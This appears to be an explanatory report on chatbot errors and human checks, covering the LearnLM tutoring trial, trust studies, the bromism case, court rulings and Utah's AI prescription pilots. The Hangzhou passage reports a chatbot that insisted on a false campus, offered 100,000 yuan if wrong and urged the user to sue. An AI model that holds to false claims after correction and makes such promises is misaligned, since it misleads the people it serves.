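*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or an online chat. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

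The seventeen tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered another 2% by one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They later reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. The true rate could be higher, because the review did not cover any errors the tutors had missed in the drafts they approved unchanged.

Even so, a low rate is plausible. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, so it had little need to invent anything. Most of the tutors' edits concerned communication, with 44.3% changing the pace, often because the pupil was losing patience with repeated questions, and 19.5% changing the tone. A fact-checking program would have passed nearly all of these drafts, including some that would have frustrated the pupils.

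| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one follow-up attempt right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did about as well as human tutors on the first two measures. Its 5.5-point advantage on the next topic is less certain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. No pupils used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' changes helped.

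### Warnings, stated doubt and citations

Few patients or pupils have a tutor to approve each message, so developers often rely on warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes. In a 2025 experiment, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson had 400 people answer reasoning and estimation questions, first alone and then with a language model's advice. They tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. These methods generally made people rely less on wrong advice but did not make them better at judging when to rely on the model, partly because they also rejected some good advice.

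A disclaimer under every answer does not show which answers are wrong. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found a similar limit with a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more often. Shorter replies may therefore make a faulty argument easier to notice but do little to help learners catch a wrong fact, such as an incorrect exam date.

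The way a chatbot words its doubt can also affect how often people accept its answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Neither phrase would help when a chatbot states an error confidently.

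In a 2025 experiment by the same lead researcher, with 308 people, a chatbot's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources therefore help if people read them closely enough to notice when they don't support the claim.

### When a human check catches errors

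Companies often answer concerns about hallucination by promising that a person will check the output. The LearnLM tutors and the statistics learners both checked a chatbot's messages, but under very different conditions. The tutors were experts checking short messages, and they could see the pupil's question and mistake. Each tutor handled an average of about 213 drafts over roughly two months. The learners were judging fluent explanations of a subject they were learning for the first time.

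Doctors can also check a chatbot's answers effectively when they have the evidence. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of answers from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. Many were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex or a feature that a heart scan had not explicitly shown. The cardiologists identified most hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had AMIE's help. AMIE also corrected itself when they questioned a false detail, but they had to notice the detail first.

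Expertise protects people much less once they have learned to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
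|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, not produced by a chatbot, so these figures don't predict how often a doctor would accept a hallucination. But the radiologists could see the image themselves, and even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. People could come to trust a chatbot in the same way if it is nearly always correct.

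*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals did better with correct AI advice than with no advice, but worse with incorrect advice. A professional who reviews a chatbot's wrong answer can therefore make it more dangerous by approving it, because the patient then has a professional's assurance that it is correct.

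People who have the right expertise may not use it. FutureEd reports on a draft study of 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the mathematics experiment, believes that teachers produced lesson material with AI and reworked it very little, and that this made the material worse. The teachers could presumably have judged the material, but checking it carefully would have taken some of the time they hoped to save.

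The same pressure applies to supervised tutoring. 82.4% of the tutors chose the ability to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. If a school gave each tutor more chats to supervise, the tutors would have less time for each draft, and the trial's results might no longer apply. The school could measure the effect by planting a few errors in the drafts, blocking those errors from reaching pupils, and recording how many the tutors caught as their workload increased.

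## Case reports, court rulings and supervised deployments

Serious harm from a chatbot's answer may be too rare for most experiments to detect. Even the trial of nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya was far too small to show whether AI advice changed their outcomes. Case reports and court records can prove that a harm is possible, and show how it happened and whom a court held responsible. But they can't show how often it happens, because doctors write up unusual patients, few people sue over small losses, and nobody keeps a record of the conversations that ended well.

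### A man who replaced table salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. The hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

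A routine blood test put his chloride at 126 mmol/L, well above the normal range of 98 to 108, although he had spent months avoiding chloride. The test can register bromide as chloride. A more specific test found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of blood, more than 230 times the top of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was well known in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. It may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions at the time.

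As he recovered, the man said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after he left.

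The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0, but they don't know how he worded his question or what reply he got. They suspect the reply was about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

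If the man received a similar reply, it may have contained no false statements. The failure would then be an omission, which a program that checked each claim separately would have missed. If ChatGPT told him to put bromide on his food, that was a dangerous factual error. Nobody can tell which happened without the log, and the only account comes from a man who was recovering from psychosis. ChatGPT was also not the sole cause, since he had already decided to give up chloride and had found a seller for the bromide.

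Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded by referring the outlet to the company's terms, which state that it does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment and that users should not rely on them as their only source.

Another patient took a chatbot's advice to a doctor before acting on it, according to a hospital doctor in training writing on the Johns Hopkins blog Biomedical Odyssey. The chatbot had made a dramatic recommendation based on a mildly abnormal test result. The writer gives the chatbot some credit for prompting the patient to look at the result and ask about it. The bromide patient seems not to have discussed his chatbot's advice with a doctor until he was in hospital.

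### Who answers for a false statement

Courts have had to decide whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Two early decisions reached opposite results.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the discount. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

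In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated a chatbot's misleading answer to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt, the customer, had to show five things: Air Canada owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

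The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Two of its sums are each out by $10, and the correct figure would be $670.88. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that produced clear terms might have a stronger defence.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, although the case is often cited as one about AI. The tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology and would apply equally to a mistake on an ordinary web page.

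The Chinese case definitely involved a language model. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an, 2026), a *People's Court Daily* report, describes the country's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When he corrected it, it still said the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It accepted the correction only when he supplied information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

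The court dismissed the claim. It held that the promise of compensation was not binding, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used the chatbot to make the offer. Under Chinese law, makers of defective products can be liable even if they were not careless, but the court held that the chatbot was a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault.

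The court found no fault. The company had put prominent warnings about inaccurate answers on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and it used retrieval-augmented generation and other common methods to improve accuracy. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or lost any money, and the court did not accept that the false information had affected his decision. Neither side appealed.

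The outcomes differed in large part because the facts did. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own policy, which the airline knew and could have checked. The Chinese company could not have checked everything its chatbot might say about every university. Moffatt also had receipts for two expensive tickets, while Liang had no proven loss. But the decisions also differ on how much checking a company can expect of its users. The Canadian tribunal thought it reasonable to trust the chatbot without looking further, whereas the Hangzhou court gave weight to warnings that answers might be wrong. Under the Hangzhou court's approach, a company can also meet its legal duty by using retrieval, even though retrieval still leaves many errors.

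Neither case concerned medical, financial or teaching advice, though Liang's question was loosely about education because he wanted to apply to a university. According to the lawyers Seagull Song and Wang Mo (2026), in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, the Hangzhou court indicated that it expects stronger technical safeguards from services for healthcare or psychological counselling, and conspicuous warnings when a professional question affects someone's safety or property. They add that the ruling leaves open what a company would owe a vulnerable user who suffered real harm.

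A German court has since taken a stricter view of warnings and links. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to subscription traps and fraud. Google argued that readers could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. In June 2026, the court ruled that the summaries were Google's own statements and ordered it to stop making the false claims. Google said it would appeal. The false statements harmed the publishers they described rather than users who relied on them, so it is unclear whether the decision would apply to cases about bad advice.

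These rulings suggest that a pension provider would struggle to deny responsibility if its chatbot misstated the provider's rules, as in the reply that added "each year". The maker of a general-purpose chatbot that made the same mistake might have a better defence, at least in China.

### Rules for brokers and schools

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to chatbots. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (December 2025). The section states that rules on supervision, customer communications, record-keeping and fair dealing apply whatever technology a firm uses. It lists hallucination among the risks and warns that a model may misinterpret rules or get client data wrong.

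The report suggests that firms test their systems before use, store prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the output. These are suggestions, not new requirements. The logs could be especially valuable when something goes wrong. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but the doctors in the bromide case had no record of what the chatbot had said. A firm that kept both the conversation and the model version could find out whether its chatbot had invented a rule, used an old document or left out a warning.

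FINRA found that firms use generative AI mainly to summarise documents and extract information, with a focus on internal efficiency. FINRA is more cautious about agents, which can act on a customer's behalf without anyone approving each step. If a chatbot misstates a fee, the customer has some chance to question it, but an agent could act on the same mistake before the customer sees it.

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A ban can prevent harm that better accuracy would not, such as the lower grades of Turkish students who had relied too heavily on a chatbot. But it could deprive pupils of closely supervised tutoring like that in the LearnLM trial, and schools have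 little control over what pupils use at home.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has tried a more gradual approach in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to relax particular state rules for a limited time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office needs the cooperation of the agency that regulates the industry. In January 2026, the state used such an agreement to let an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

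In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for that pilot to stop. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer for the pilot's first phase, but in later phases the AI would renew prescriptions before a physician reviewed them. Officials also pointed out that the system could not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances, and had to pass complicated cases to a physician.

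In October 2026, the state went further and allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne. Adults scan their faces with a phone and answer questions about their health. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the system accepts only mild to moderate cases and refers the rest to a doctor. The fixed list prevents the system from inventing a drug, but the system can still pick the wrong one or miss a reason not to prescribe.

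ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's plan for reducing supervision.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral to a physician |

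Becker's Hospital Review describes the final sample as weekly rather than monthly. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The legal terms differ sharply from those OpenAI cited in the bromide case. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by its system's output. The company must also show the state its terms of service before the launch. The agreement lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement.

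Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article about whether an AI prescribing system needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration as a medical device, and whether AI prescribing could conflict with federal law, which requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe.

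### What a run without errors proves

A run of 100 or 500 patients without a serious error would be reassuring, but it would prove little about rare errors. If the chance of an error is p for each patient and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, known as the upper 95% bound:

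p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The bound is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The table also covers the renewal pilot. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians in the pilot review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

| Patients without an error | Upper 95% bound | Chance of such a run if 1 case in 200 goes wrong | Chance if 1 in 1,000 goes wrong |
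|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.2% | 29% |

A system that made a serious error with one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of getting through its first 500 patients without one. If 100,000 people then used it, about 100 of them would be affected by such an error. To lower the upper bound on the serious error rate to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients in a row without a serious error.

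The 95% agreement target is looser still. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements would be harmless, because two dermatologists might also choose different creams. Agreement doesn't guarantee safety, because if a patient forgets to mention an allergy, physicians who see only the same questionnaire may approve the same mistake.

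The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the system stays the same. If the company replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, it would have to start counting again.

Sampling in the third stage will catch some errors that the earlier stages missed, but slowly. Suppose one of the 1,000 prescriptions the system issues each month is wrong. Unless the patient reports a side effect from the error, a 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including it. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months of the agreement. Over that time, a physician would have about a 61% chance of seeing at least one of the nine errors.

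The pilot is still a sensible way to extend trust, mainly because it limits the damage an error can do. Acne is rarely urgent, the treatments go on the skin, and patients can message a physician at any time. A system that adjusted insulin doses could pass the same three stages with the same clean record, but an error rate of 0.6% would be far too high.
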